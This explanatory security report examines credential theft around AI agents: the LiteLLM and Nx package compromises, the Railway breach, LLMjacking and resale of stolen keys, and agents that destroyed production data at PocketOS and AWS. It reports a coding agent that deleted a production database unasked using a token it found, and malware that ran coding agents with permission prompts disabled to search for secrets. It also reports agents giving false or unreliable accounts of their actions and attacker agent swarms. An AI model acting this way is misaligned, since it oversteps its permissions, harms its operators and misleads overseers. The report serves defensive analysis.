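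Developers could have avoided the malicious versions by pinning the exact version of each package. LiteLLM's official Docker image was safe because it pinned its packages. PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore packages published in the last few days. A one-day cooldown would have been enough here. But a cooldown works only if somebody else discovers the malware before it ends, and in this case the discovery depended on the attackers' mistake. Neither measure limits what a malicious package can read once it is installed.

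### The damage so far

In August 2026 the security firm CloudSEK published an index of a dataset built from roughly 434,000 files that it believes the attackers captured. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the data shows potential exposure at more than 2,500 organisations, but stresses that this is not a count of victims. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) says the attack harvested secrets from that many organisations, which this evidence does not establish.

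At least one company, Mercor, has confirmed a breach. Mercor provides training data to large AI companies, and the breach may have exposed company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

Australian police charged two men in August over their alleged roles in TeamPCP, but arrests don't revoke stolen credentials. The FBI's July alert, *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), tells affected organisations to treat the stolen credentials as a lasting risk, because associated criminals are likely to use them long after the theft.

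### The Nx compromise of August 2025

Seven months before the LiteLLM attack, attackers used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building and testing JavaScript projects. The malware ran during installation and collected environment variables, GitHub tokens, and tokens for npm, the main index of JavaScript packages.

It also looked for AI coding tools on the victim's machine, including Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, it ran the tool with permission prompts turned off and instructions to search for files likely to contain secrets. The LiteLLM malware searched a long but fixed list of places, whereas a coding tool can also recognise a password in a file with an unusual name, and it already has the user's access to the disk.

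The Nx malware uploaded what it found to public repositories in the victims' own GitHub accounts. Anyone could copy the files, which made the theft worse but also let outsiders measure it. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, counted 2,349 distinct secrets in the uploads. The security company Wiz found that attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 5,500 private repositories public.

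### Would the secrets have been safer elsewhere?

The LiteLLM malware took files as well as environment variables, so moving a key from a variable to a .env file would not have protected it. The malware also attacked Amazon's secrets manager, which stores secrets encrypted, releases them to authorised programs and logs each release.

A program on an Amazon virtual machine can request temporary credentials for the machine's role from a local address, the metadata service. The malware requested these credentials, and used whatever Amazon credentials it found to list the secrets in the secrets manager and request the value of each one. If the role had permission to read the secrets, Amazon's service would return them, so the malware didn't have to break the encryption. When StepSecurity ran the package in a controlled environment, it recorded a request to the metadata service within seconds.

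So the objection applies to a secrets manager that lets the agent's account read everything it stores, but not to one that lets the account read very little. The table shows what would probably have happened to each kind of credential on an infected machine.

| Credential | Could this malware take it? | What would limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key in an environment variable, .env file or cloud credential file | Yes | Only the key's own scope, until the owner cancels it |
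| Secret in Amazon's manager, where the role can list and read everything | Yes, with all the others | The same, although the manager's logs can show which secrets to replace |
| Secret in Amazon's manager, where the role can read one named secret but cannot list them | Probably not, because the malware asked for a list first | Malware that knew the name could take that secret, but no others |
| Temporary credentials for the machine's role | Yes | They expire within hours, but a backdoor can request new ones |
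| Key held by a credential proxy on a separate machine | No | The malware could still send requests through the proxy while it was running |

A program can also fetch a secret when it needs it and keep it only in memory. This might have worked against the LiteLLM malware, since the published analyses describe it reading files and environments but don't mention it searching other programs' memory. It isn't a dependable defence, though, because the malicious Trivy components copied the memory of the program running the build, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026).

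Datadog Security Labs advises victims to work out both what the affected process could read on the machine and what it could fetch on demand. Developers can work this out before an attack. The answer depends heavily on the permissions of the agent's account, so limiting those permissions protects secrets as well as data.

LiteLLM's maintainers have since adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replaces the stored publishing token with a short-lived one for each release. They have also split testing, scanning and publishing into separate environments. Without this separation, a malicious scanner running in the publishing step might request a new token.

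Agent operators can separate their secrets in a similar way, by running the gateway on its own machine and giving each agent only a limited gateway key. A malicious package in an agent would then find that one key instead of every provider's key. But the gateway has its own dependencies, and a malicious package there could still take all the provider keys.

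## Stored environment variables stolen from hosting platforms: Railway, October 2026

A hosting company keeps a copy of each key that a developer pastes into its settings page, so a large host holds keys for many customers. Anyone who breaks into that store can take keys from all of them without tricking an agent or planting a malicious package. In October 2026 an attacker did this at Railway, which builds and runs developers' programs. Railway was also involved in a separate incident, the PocketOS deletion.

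Railway's *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the attack hour by hour. The attacker needed a software flaw to get in, but then made much of their progress because internal systems accepted a credential for more than Railway had intended.

### From a build credential to the source code

Before running a customer's program, Railway builds it, turning the source files into a package that its machines can start. In October it ran builds for several customers on the same virtual machine and relied on software to keep them apart. At 07:28 UTC on 20 October, 38 minutes after first probing this system, the attacker used a previously unknown flaw to get partly out of a build and read some of the machine's own files. Those files contained a credential, which the attacker took. Build servers used it to log in to other internal systems, for example to store a finished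 package.

Railway intended this credential only for build work. The attacker tried it on various systems, at first without success. But Railway managed parts of the build process with Temporal, a program that schedules tasks and records their steps, and Temporal accepted the credential as that of a trusted client. The attacker could then call functions meant for Railway's own software and read the records of earlier builds, 353 of them according to the technology news site iTnews.

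A credential's scope depends on every system that receives it, as well as on the credential itself. Each system has to check what the credential is for as well as whether it is genuine. Railway's build credential had a narrow purpose, but an administrator who looked up that purpose would not have learned what Temporal allowed the credential's holder to do.

The records included variables that customers had passed to their builds, so the attacker could read some secrets before reaching the main store. One record was for Railway's own support site, which runs on Railway and is built from a repository that holds the code for many of the company's services. The build credential could fetch saved copies of a repository, which Railway keeps to speed up later builds. The attacker used the credential to download Railway's source code. Cooper and colleagues found no indication that the attacker downloaded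 customers' code in the same way.

At 13:58, six and a half hours after the break-in, the on-call engineer received an alert about unusual requests to the store of finished builds. Railway halted builds at 17:03 and replaced the stolen credential at 17:28. It also fixed the flaw and restricted which systems the build servers could reach. When builds resumed, the attacker tried again to break out of one and failed. The engineers thought they had closed the route, but they did not yet know that the attacker had the source code.

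### From the source code to customers' variables

Code that contains no secrets passes The Twelve-Factor App's test, but it can still help an intruder by showing how a company's internal systems trust one another. According to Cooper and colleagues, the copied code gave the attacker a privileged view of how Railway works. The attacker could have many AI agents look for weaknesses in parallel and then move quickly between systems.

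The key weakness was a misconfigured identity binding in Railway's deployment pipeline, the automated process that releases new versions of its own software. Antipov (2026), in *$740 тыс. за чужие ИИ-запросы*, says the misconfiguration involved OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one system confirm the identity of another. Typically, a deployment job sends the cloud provider a signed statement identifying itself and receives temporary credentials in return. The binding is the rule that sets which access each statement grants. If the rule is too loose, a job under an attacker's control can qualify.

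PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which LiteLLM adopted after its own breach, also rely on OIDC, so there too somebody has to write the rule correctly.

With temporary access to Railway's cloud infrastructure, the attacker obtained an SSH key and used it to get into a management server. Antipov reports that the attacker found the means there to decrypt customers' environment variables. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* adds that the attacker reached credentials for the production database that held the encrypted variables. Between 04:42 and 07:14 on 21 October, the attacker sent requests to Railway's key management service, which controls the encryption keys. Railway halted builds again at 07:22 and had removed the attacker by 09:24, about 26 hours after the break-in.

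The decryption began more than eleven hours after Railway replaced the build credential. The attacker could no longer use the old credential but still had what they had learned with it.

### Why encryption at rest did not help

Railway encrypted its customers' stored variables. This is called encryption at rest, and it protects data from someone who takes a disk or copies a database but doesn't have the encryption key. A running program needs the real values, though. Programs often start and restart with nobody there to type in a password, so some part of a hosting platform must be able to decrypt customers' variables automatically.

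The attacker obtained a credential that allowed decryption requests, and could then make them just as Railway's own systems did. The LiteLLM malware attacked Amazon's secrets manager in a similar way, by making permitted requests with somebody else's credentials.

Encryption did have one smaller benefit, because the decryption requests left a trace. Antipov writes that the logs show which environments the attacker may have decrypted, but not exactly which values were stolen. If Railway had stored the variables as plain text, a single copy of the database would have exposed everything in it.

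### What the attacker took and who paid

Railway's customers keep their projects in workspaces. Railway estimates that the attacker decrypted variables in at most 1.85% of them, or about 100,000 workspaces. EconoTimes' *Railway Says Variables in Up to 100,000 Workspaces Could Have Been Exposed* (2026) reports that investigators could not identify which stored values the attacker recovered, so the attacker may have recovered nothing from some of those workspaces.

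According to iTnews, database logs show that the attacker searched for variables with names that matched AI providers' keys, and preferred customers who had stored many variables. A conventional name such as OPENAI_API_KEY makes a key easier for an attacker to find, though it also makes it easier for Codex's filter to remove. An unusual name would have been a weak defence, since an attacker who can decrypt an environment can often recognise a key by its format. The searches also turned up secrets for cloud services, databases and payment systems, but Antipov notes that Railway has no evidence of anyone getting into customers' databases.

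The attacker also took tokens for outside accounts, such as GitHub accounts, that 1,852 users had linked to Railway. That count is confirmed, unlike the figure for workspaces. Railway revoked the tokens and found no sign that anyone had used them to log in to Railway.

Railway estimates that unauthorised AI use on the stolen keys cost about $740,000. Providers initially billed the customers who owned the keys, and each provider decided whether to refund them. By the time of Railway's report, Amazon and Google had begun refunds under their fraud policies, while OpenAI and SpaceXSI were reviewing claims one by one. Anthropic was still in discussions. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models through one account, was refusing refunds under its terms. Railway promised to cover any charges the providers would not refund.

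Railway's first public notice, *Security Disclosure* (Cooper, 2026), appeared about thirteen hours after the decryption ended. Cooper advised all users, affected or not, to replace every secret they had stored with Railway, and said the company had asked AI providers to revoke keys proactively. But Railway had also paused all deployments, and did not restore builds on every plan until 22:49 the next day. A customer who cancelled a key immediately could therefore have been left with a live agent that had no working key, and no way to deploy a version with a new one. The agent would stop working, but that is still better than paying for requests made by someone else with a stolen key.

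### Other platforms in the same weeks

Railway was the sixth of nine companies that the security firm Wiz listed on 30 October. Read and McCarthy (2026) compiled the list from public disclosures in *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*. The list grew to 14 platforms by 7 November and later to 15. On 23 November, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) counted twenty more related incidents since the first list in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, though these may not all have involved the same kind of platform.

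| Company | What it does | Date in Wiz's list | How the attacker got in, by the company's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | Runs AI models for other companies | 6 October | With internal credentials |
| Zeabur | Hosts applications | 14 October | With stolen credentials |
| OpenCode | Makes a coding agent, and a console that stores users' model keys | 16–17 October | Through a "legacy system" |
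| Railway | Hosts applications | 20 October | Through a flaw in its build system |
| Warp | Makes a command-line program with built-in agents | 23 October | Probably through an outside supplier |
| Northflank | Hosts applications | 30 October | Still under investigation in early November |

Read and McCarthy found no single vulnerability or dependency that linked the attacks. Wiz lacked the evidence to attribute them all to one group, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The public reports all describe attackers searching stored environment variables, especially for keys to AI models.

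At Fireworks, the intruder read variables from a limited number of accounts. The variables belonged to evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. The company found no evidence that the intruder had reached models, training data or customers' queries. One affected customer was Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. Fireworks also warned its customers that deleting a key from its platform does not cancel it. The owner has to revoke it with the company that issued it.

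Northflank, which learned of its breach from Wiz, told customers to assume that every environment variable was compromised. It later confirmed that some customers had reported unauthorised use of their AI keys. Zeabur is shutting down because of its breach.

OpenCode Console manages users' keys for several model companies. OpenCode said 1.4% of Console users were affected, in a statement reproduced in Financiarul's *Clienții Railway trebuie să revoce și să înlocuiască cheile de acces*. Some of them found charges ranging from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). Seemant Sehgal, whose company BreachLock sells security testing, told the magazine that customers should use a separate key for each project and have the provider cap spending on each key. METR's stolen key had no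 spending cap.

Alex Stamos, the security chief at the coding company Cognition, said that keys stolen from Fireworks had helped attackers get into Cursor, whose extension store then distributed a malicious copy of the Claude Code extension. Stamos presented this as preliminary, and Infobae notes that statements from Cursor and Fireworks do not confirm the connection between the two breaches.

### Tested within half an hour, used days later

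Wiz tracked two stolen keys that belonged to large organisations and had leaked from one of these platforms, which Wiz does not name. The keys gave access to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from many companies. The first misuse came within 30 minutes of the theft, when someone using a home internet address sent one request with each key during a one-minute sweep through keys from several organisations. A request for Claude Fable 5.1 failed, and a later one for Opus 5.5 worked.

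For several days afterwards, Read and McCarthy saw only 14 to 120 calls a day. The same small program called with both keys, about a minute apart, which suggests that one automated job was checking whether the keys still worked.

Four days after the first test, someone used the first key to try each available model once, and heavy use began a few hours later. Over thirty hours the key carried about 800,000 calls, or more than seven a second, until its owner dealt with the problem. About 90% succeeded. The key's permissions allowed requests to Amazon's data centres around the world. Amazon limits how fast a customer can send requests, but spreading the load across regions kept the share of throttled calls to about 6%. If the key had worked only in the regions its owner used, the thief would probably have hit those limits much sooner.

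The second key was misused despite having restrictions. After seven days it turned up in what looked like a resale pool, a collection of stolen keys that a seller uses to offer access to models. A single address made about 1.7 million calls with it in 13 hours, and more than a million succeeded. Use of the two keys probably cost more than $100,000 at list prices, so Railway's much larger total could have come from a fairly small number of keys.

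Earlier cases also showed a gap between theft and heavy use. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* describes an experiment in which the security company Permiso left an Amazon key in a public file in June 2024. Strangers tried the key within minutes, but large-scale use began only about 40 days later, with more than 75,000 prompts in two days. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* for the first half of 2026 reports that other groups used stolen credentials months after the original theft.

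The gap gives a key's owner some time to replace it. If the Railway thieves kept to the timetable Wiz observed, a customer who replaced a key on the day of Railway's notice would have been too late to prevent the test but days ahead of the expensive use. The test is hard to spot unless somebody is watching for unfamiliar addresses, because one more request barely stands out on a key that normally carries thousands.

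### Amazon's view of the ARTEX thefts

Cooper and colleagues write that, according to Wiz, the attacker's agents ran on software similar to ARTEX. ARTEX is a free, open-source program for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. An operator gives ARTEX a target and a goal, a planning agent divides the goal into tasks, and worker agents carry them out. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp also reported signs of an "agent swarm".

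The shared tool is weak evidence of who was responsible, because ARTEX has hundreds of modified copies and McCarthy and Ramati warn that many unrelated operators use it. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* mentions that one of these operators was behind attacks Microsoft reported in October.

Amazon got an unusually detailed view of the ARTEX campaign that used stolen keys to run its search for more keys. The attackers' agents sent requests to Amazon decoys that imitated popular services for reaching AI models, and those requests included the agents' instructions and their notes on earlier work. Cybernews dates the campaign from 3 October to 5 November.

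The notes named hundreds of targets. Most of those Amazon described were self-hosted applications left open to the internet, including LiteLLM gateways and Dify, a tool for building AI applications. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* reports that the agents got in through default administrator passwords, half-finished installations, exposed settings files and other routes. Their operators told them to favour companies' production sites over personal projects, and to grade each credential by whether it worked and what it could reach.

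Amazon could not verify every result in these notes, and some of the named targets may never have been breached. It concluded with moderate confidence that the operators belonged to several separate groups connected to China. The evidence included prompts in simplified Chinese, Chinese time-zone settings and the choice of targets.

McCarthy and Ramati describe a different campaign of this kind, in which much of the damage came through an over-privileged service account. The attacker stole a service account's token from a container running an ordinary application. That account could create containers with access to the host machine's whole disk, so the attacker created one and collected the token of every service account on the machine. One of these tokens belonged to a certificate management tool and could read the secrets of the software deployment system, which gave the attacker control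 of the entire cluster. Applications rarely need permission to create such containers, and without it the first token would have been far less useful to the attacker.

Thefts on this scale continued into November. TechRadar's *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* describes a campaign that the security firm CloudSEK traced between 9 and 19 November. The attackers watched certificate transparency logs for new applications, as METR suspects its own attacker did, and broke in through a known flaw in a popular web framework. The stolen data included 2,989 AI credentials, and the attackers used some of the stolen AI accounts to run the campaign.

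### Distillation or resale

Railway and OpenCode believe the attackers wanted material for distillation, the training of one AI model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Distillation takes a very large number of answers, which stolen keys let attackers get for free. CommandCode, another company on Wiz's list, gave the same explanation for its breach. Cooper and colleagues think the attacker meant to sell the keys to "transfer stations", middlemen who pass requests on to the model companies. iTnews reports that Railway has not established whether the attacker ran any of these services.

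Fireworks linked its breach to a criminal group that practises LLMjacking, the theft of access to AI models at the owner's expense, often for resale. Read and McCarthy think the thefts are profitable mainly because the access can be resold, and they treat distillation as one source of demand among others. They do not claim that any AI laboratory ordered the attacks.

These accounts are compatible, because a reseller can serve distillers and ordinary users with the same key. The pattern of use doesn't show who was using the keys either. Anthropic's Opus models received three quarters of the successful calls on Wiz's first key, but a distiller and somebody who wanted cheap help with programming would both choose strong models.

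The content of the requests would be much better evidence. Permiso turned on logging for its decoy account in 2024, so it could read what the thieves' customers wrote, and most of it was sexual roleplay with chatbot characters. That market may have changed a lot in two years. A hosting company that has lost its customers' keys usually can't see what anyone asks the models, so Railway's and OpenCode's explanations are best read as informed guesses.

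### Vercel and the variables marked sensitive

Six months before the Railway attack, an attacker breached another hosting company, Vercel, but could not reach some customers' variables. The breach began at Context.ai, which makes an AI tool that a Vercel employee used. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker moved from there to the employee's Google account, then to the employee's Vercel account, and then into Vercel's internal systems. The attacker then listed and decrypted customers' "non-sensitive" environment variables.

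Vercel's customers could mark a variable as sensitive, which prevented even Vercel's staff from reading it back. The attacker could not read marked variables, according to Vercel's bulletin as quoted in DevOps Daily's *The Vercel April 2026 Security Incident*. The other variables were "non-sensitive" only because nobody had marked them. Many customers had evidently left secrets unmarked, since GitGuardian's *Vercel April 2026 incident* notes that Vercel had to ask customers to replace secrets stored in these variables. Marking was optional at the time, and *Context AI Vercel breach* says that Vercel changed this afterwards.

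Accounts conflict on whether the unmarked variables were encrypted. Trend Micro writes that they were not encrypted at rest, but SANS, a security training organisation, reports that Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said the company encrypts all customer variables. Rauch's version fits better with the bulletin, which describes the attacker decrypting them. It made little difference to customers, because an intruder with an employee's access could get the plain values either way. Marking a variable protected it because staff could no longer read its value, so an intruder using an employee's access couldn't either.

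Marking variables as "sensitive", as on Vercel, might not have helped at Railway, where the attacker reached a credential that the platform used for decryption. DevOps Daily reports that Vercel's attacker never got into the systems that build and run customers' programs. Those systems must be able to obtain a sensitive variable's real value so that the customer's program can use it.

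## Agents that destroyed production systems: PocketOS and Amazon's Kiro

In April 2026, a Railway customer's own coding agent found a valid token and used it to delete the customer's production database. No intruder was involved, unlike six months later, when an attacker decrypted Railway customers' variables. Four months before the deletion, Amazon had an outage that the Financial Times linked to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. After each incident, people disagreed about whether to blame the model or the permissions it had used.

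### From a staging task to a deleted database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies and similar businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder described the deletion on X the day after it happened. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company was using Cursor's agent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April, the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before making them in production, the live version.

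The agent ran into a credential mismatch, which Crane does not describe further. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a Railway service's data, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a Railway API token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains with Railway's command-line program.

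The agent then sent Railway's API a single request containing the token and the identifier of the volume, which held the production database. The API required no confirmation, and by Crane's account the deletion took nine seconds.

Neither Crane nor Railway fully explains how an agent working in staging came to delete production data. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is that volume in a specific environment. If staging and production shared one volume, the agent could have found its identifier in staging, and deleting the volume would have removed the production data too.

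### Two days without the data

PocketOS seemed to have lost its recent backups as well. Railway's documentation page *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and the newest copy Crane could find after the deletion was three months old. PocketOS restored it. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The newest rental companies were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

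More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway recovered it on Sunday. ABC News interviewed Crane and obtained a statement from Cooper, Railway's chief executive. Both said the recovery took about 30 minutes once they were in touch (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). That figure excludes the time Crane spent waiting for an answer, which was most of the delay.

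Abdelwahab, a member of Railway's developer relations staff, writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The dashboard showed the backups as unavailable because the agent's request had set off a cascading delete, which also removes the records attached to a deleted item. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is running again with all its data.

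Crane was therefore wrong to say that the backups were gone, though the conclusion was reasonable because Railway's documentation and dashboard both suggested it. In an older support thread, *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny had already worried about accidentally wiping production and losing the backups too.

### Whether a narrower token existed

Crane and Railway disagree most sharply about tokens. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it has an administrator's full power, and that customers could not restrict one by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that "the right scope existed" and lists four levels of access. Railway's *Public API* describes the same levels:

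| Credential | What it reaches | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner can reach, in every workspace | Personal scripts |
| Workspace token | Everything in one workspace | A team's shared automation |
| Project token | One environment in one project | Deployments |
| OAuth access token | Whatever the user agrees to share | Outside applications acting for a user |

PocketOS had an account token, the broadest of the four.

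Crane was mistaken about environments. Railway's *Public API Reference* already described project tokens that worked in only one environment in January 2026. In the late 2025 support thread *How do I create new environment via CLI?*, a customer, devilirika, was unable to create an environment with a project token because the token was confined to staging.

Crane has a better case on operations. In September 2026, the Railway customer 0xsikipon reported in *Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes* that project tokens can create, update and delete volumes, but can't rename them. The report came five months after the deletion, so it doesn't prove what a project token allowed in April. If the rule was the same then, a project token for PocketOS's production environment could also have deleted the database. Crane would presumably have needed such a token to manage the live service's domains. A staging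 token should have stopped the agent, but it would have been useless for managing those domains.

Crane and Abdelwahab nearly agree about the page where customers create tokens. Crane says it gave no warning that a token made for domains could delete volumes. Abdelwahab concedes that the page did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required. To get an account token, a customer selects "No workspace" from a menu, which a customer could easily take to mean less access. Railway's documentation did explain that such a token reaches all of the owner's resources, but customers had to look that up.

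Other customers were also confused about the tokens. In early 2026 jjao, in the thread *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, had not realised that account and workspace tokens were different. The workspace token could not do what jjao wanted, and the advice there was to use an account token.

### Where a different permission would have stopped the deletion

The agent took several steps before the data disappeared, and at each step a different permission could have stopped it or saved the data.

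| What happened | What would have prevented it | Could PocketOS have had this in April 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read a token in an unrelated file | File access limited to what the task needed | Yes, by running the agent in a sandbox |
| The agent sent a request to Railway's API | A network rule that blocked the API, or a person's approval for the command | Yes, with rules enforced outside the model |
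| The token worked on production | A project token for staging only | Yes, but not for managing production's domains |
| The token allowed deletion | A token that could only change domains | No, according to Crane |
| Railway deleted the volume at once | A waiting period | Only for deletions made in the dashboard |
| The backups disappeared from view with the volume | A copy stored elsewhere, under a login the agent could not read | Yes, by exporting the database regularly |

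A domains-only token would have suited Crane's purpose exactly, but it was apparently the one remedy PocketOS could not choose. Restricting the agent's file access would have protected the most, because it would also have hidden any other credentials on the machine. But Crane does not say where the file containing the token was. If it was in the project folder for the staging task, a sandbox that gave the agent the whole folder would not have hidden the token.

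PocketOS's project rules and Cursor's system prompt both included instructions to avoid destructive actions. One rule the agent later quoted was about irreversible Git commands, and the agent had to use its own judgement to extend it to databases. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advisory, and that the API and the token system have to enforce the limits.

The export in the last row is still worth making. Railway's database guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, says that only copies customers export and store elsewhere will survive the deletion of a volume or project. PocketOS recovered because Railway had disaster copies, which the guide does not list as an option for customers.

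### The 48-hour delay

Railway's main change after the incident was to delay deletions. Its dashboard had already held deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the API removed them immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, announced the same 48-hour delay for deletions through the API, and Railway also delayed the deletion of backups. Cooper said the agent had used a "legacy endpoint", but the endpoint was part of the public API, and Abdelwahab acknowledges that customers' automated scripts relied on it to delete volumes immediately.

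When somebody requests a deletion, Railway emails the customer a link to undo it, its support staff told meirelon in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*. Another support reply, in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), adds that nobody can shorten the waiting period. A fixed waiting period is useful against an agent, which might otherwise find the setting and turn it off.

The delay lets the customer restore a deleted volume, but only if somebody notices in time. Had it applied to PocketOS, the Friday afternoon deletion would have become permanent on Sunday afternoon. Crane noticed within minutes, but a small company whose agent runs unattended over a weekend might not. The live service would presumably still fail until somebody restored the volume. The delay also doesn't stop an agent with a broad token from reading or overwriting customers' records.

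In May a customer reported losing all production data while replacing a volume (muckenhammer-create, 2026, *Production Data Loss*). The customer was told that the 48 hours apply to a deleted volume but not to a wiped one, which is emptied but not removed.

Delayed deletion can be confusing too. Meirelon saw that the deleted volumes were still listed, assumed the requests had failed, and kept repeating them. An agent could easily draw the same conclusion and try something more drastic.

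### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent for its reasons. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the environments shared the volume's identifier, and had broken every principle it had been given. Crane called the reply a written confession, and it became the most widely quoted part of the story.

The reply is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the database. The model generated it from its context, which by then contained the commands, the rules, and a question from someone who had just lost a database. An apology that matches the broken rules to the commands is a likely response, whatever led the model to choose deletion. Unless some of its earlier reasoning is still in the context, the model has no record of why it acted. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*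 also advised readers to be cautious about details from the chatbot.

Parts of the reply can be checked against other evidence. The request to Railway exists, and Crane confirms that nobody asked for a deletion. Staging and production could plausibly have shared the identifier, given how Railway organises volumes, but the agent's statement does not confirm this. The reply also does not establish that the agent "guessed" as a person would, by noticing a doubt and ignoring it.

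Agents have been wrong about simpler matters than their own motives, such as whether deleted data can be recovered. In July 2025 an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted live data belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin during a freeze on changes. When questioned, it said it had panicked, according to Fortune (2025). The software engineer Vanlightly recounts that the agent also told Lemkin the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin tried a rollback and it worked.

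In May 2026 Railway's own assistant made the opposite mistake, telling a customer that it had erased a database volume and created a new one. The customer's post, *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026), included screenshots in which both changes were marked as discarded, so Railway had never applied them. The assistant could only propose changes for the customer to review, and that limit protected the data. After an incident, the platform's logs are more reliable than the agent's own account of what happened.

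### Credentials nobody gave the agent

Some critics told Crane that PocketOS had given its agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society.

This defence fails because Railway's API only checked whether the token was valid. It would be fair if the intruder were an employee, who would know that a colleague's key was the colleague's. Abdelwahab writes that the API treated the agent's request the same way as one from a deployment script. In practice, an agent's permissions include those of every credential it can read, regardless of who created the credential or why. A list of only the credentials PocketOS had assigned to the agent would have omitted the token the agent used.

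Narrowing an agent's own credentials can therefore improve security less than an operator expects. The agent will be denied access more often, and some agents respond to a denial by looking for another way in, as one did in the experiment by Jha and colleagues.

An agent can also find credentials outside its operator's systems. In May 2026, Google's Gemini broke into three real companies during a security test run by the company Irregular, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. It got into one by guessing passwords and into the other two with working credentials it had found in public code repositories. Somebody had accidentally left the test system connected to the internet. Google said the model stopped once it recognised that the companies were real.

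Railway now encourages customers to connect agents through its MCP server instead of giving them stored tokens. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces or projects to share, and the agent's program receives a short-lived token. Railway says the permissions also come in viewer, member and admin levels, so a customer can limit what an agent does within them. This is an improvement on the token PocketOS used.

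Abdelwahab goes further and writes that it is impossible for an agent to "go rogue" because the server offers only predefined tools. That claim is too strong, because the PocketOS agent did its damage by calling the API directly, and an agent connected through the MCP server could do the same if an old account token were still stored in a file. A customer who switches to the new method also has to find and cancel the old tokens.

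### The Kiro outage

In the Amazon case, the permissions belonged to the engineer using the agent. The Financial Times reported in early 2026 that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025. According to a summary of the report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes to a system used by customers, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

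The Financial Times based its account on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, one of them called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* adds that the affected service was in parts of mainland China.

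In a reply published the next day, Amazon attributed the disruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Amazon said the incident affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 geographic regions. Customers use Cost Explorer to see their spending, so their own programs could keep running without it. Amazon also said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

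Amazon called the event brief and, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, objected to the word "outage". But its published reply gives no duration, so it does not contradict the figure of 13 hours. The Financial Times reported at least two incidents, while Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

Amazon says it introduced numerous safeguards afterwards, but it names only one, mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for an agent. If a colleague reviews only an engineer's decision to grant a role, the agent can still use that role for an action neither person expected. Reviewing each change would be more likely to catch a deletion, but it would take up much of the time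 the agent saves.

### Blaming the model or the permissions

Despite the argument over the Kiro outage, both accounts describe a role with overly broad permissions. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts unless the user configures it differently. According to The Verge's summary of the Financial Times report, Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, but the agent had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made wider than intended.

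They disagree about whether the agent's choice was also a cause. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. GeekWire described the underlying question as who, or what, is responsible when an agent's work goes wrong.

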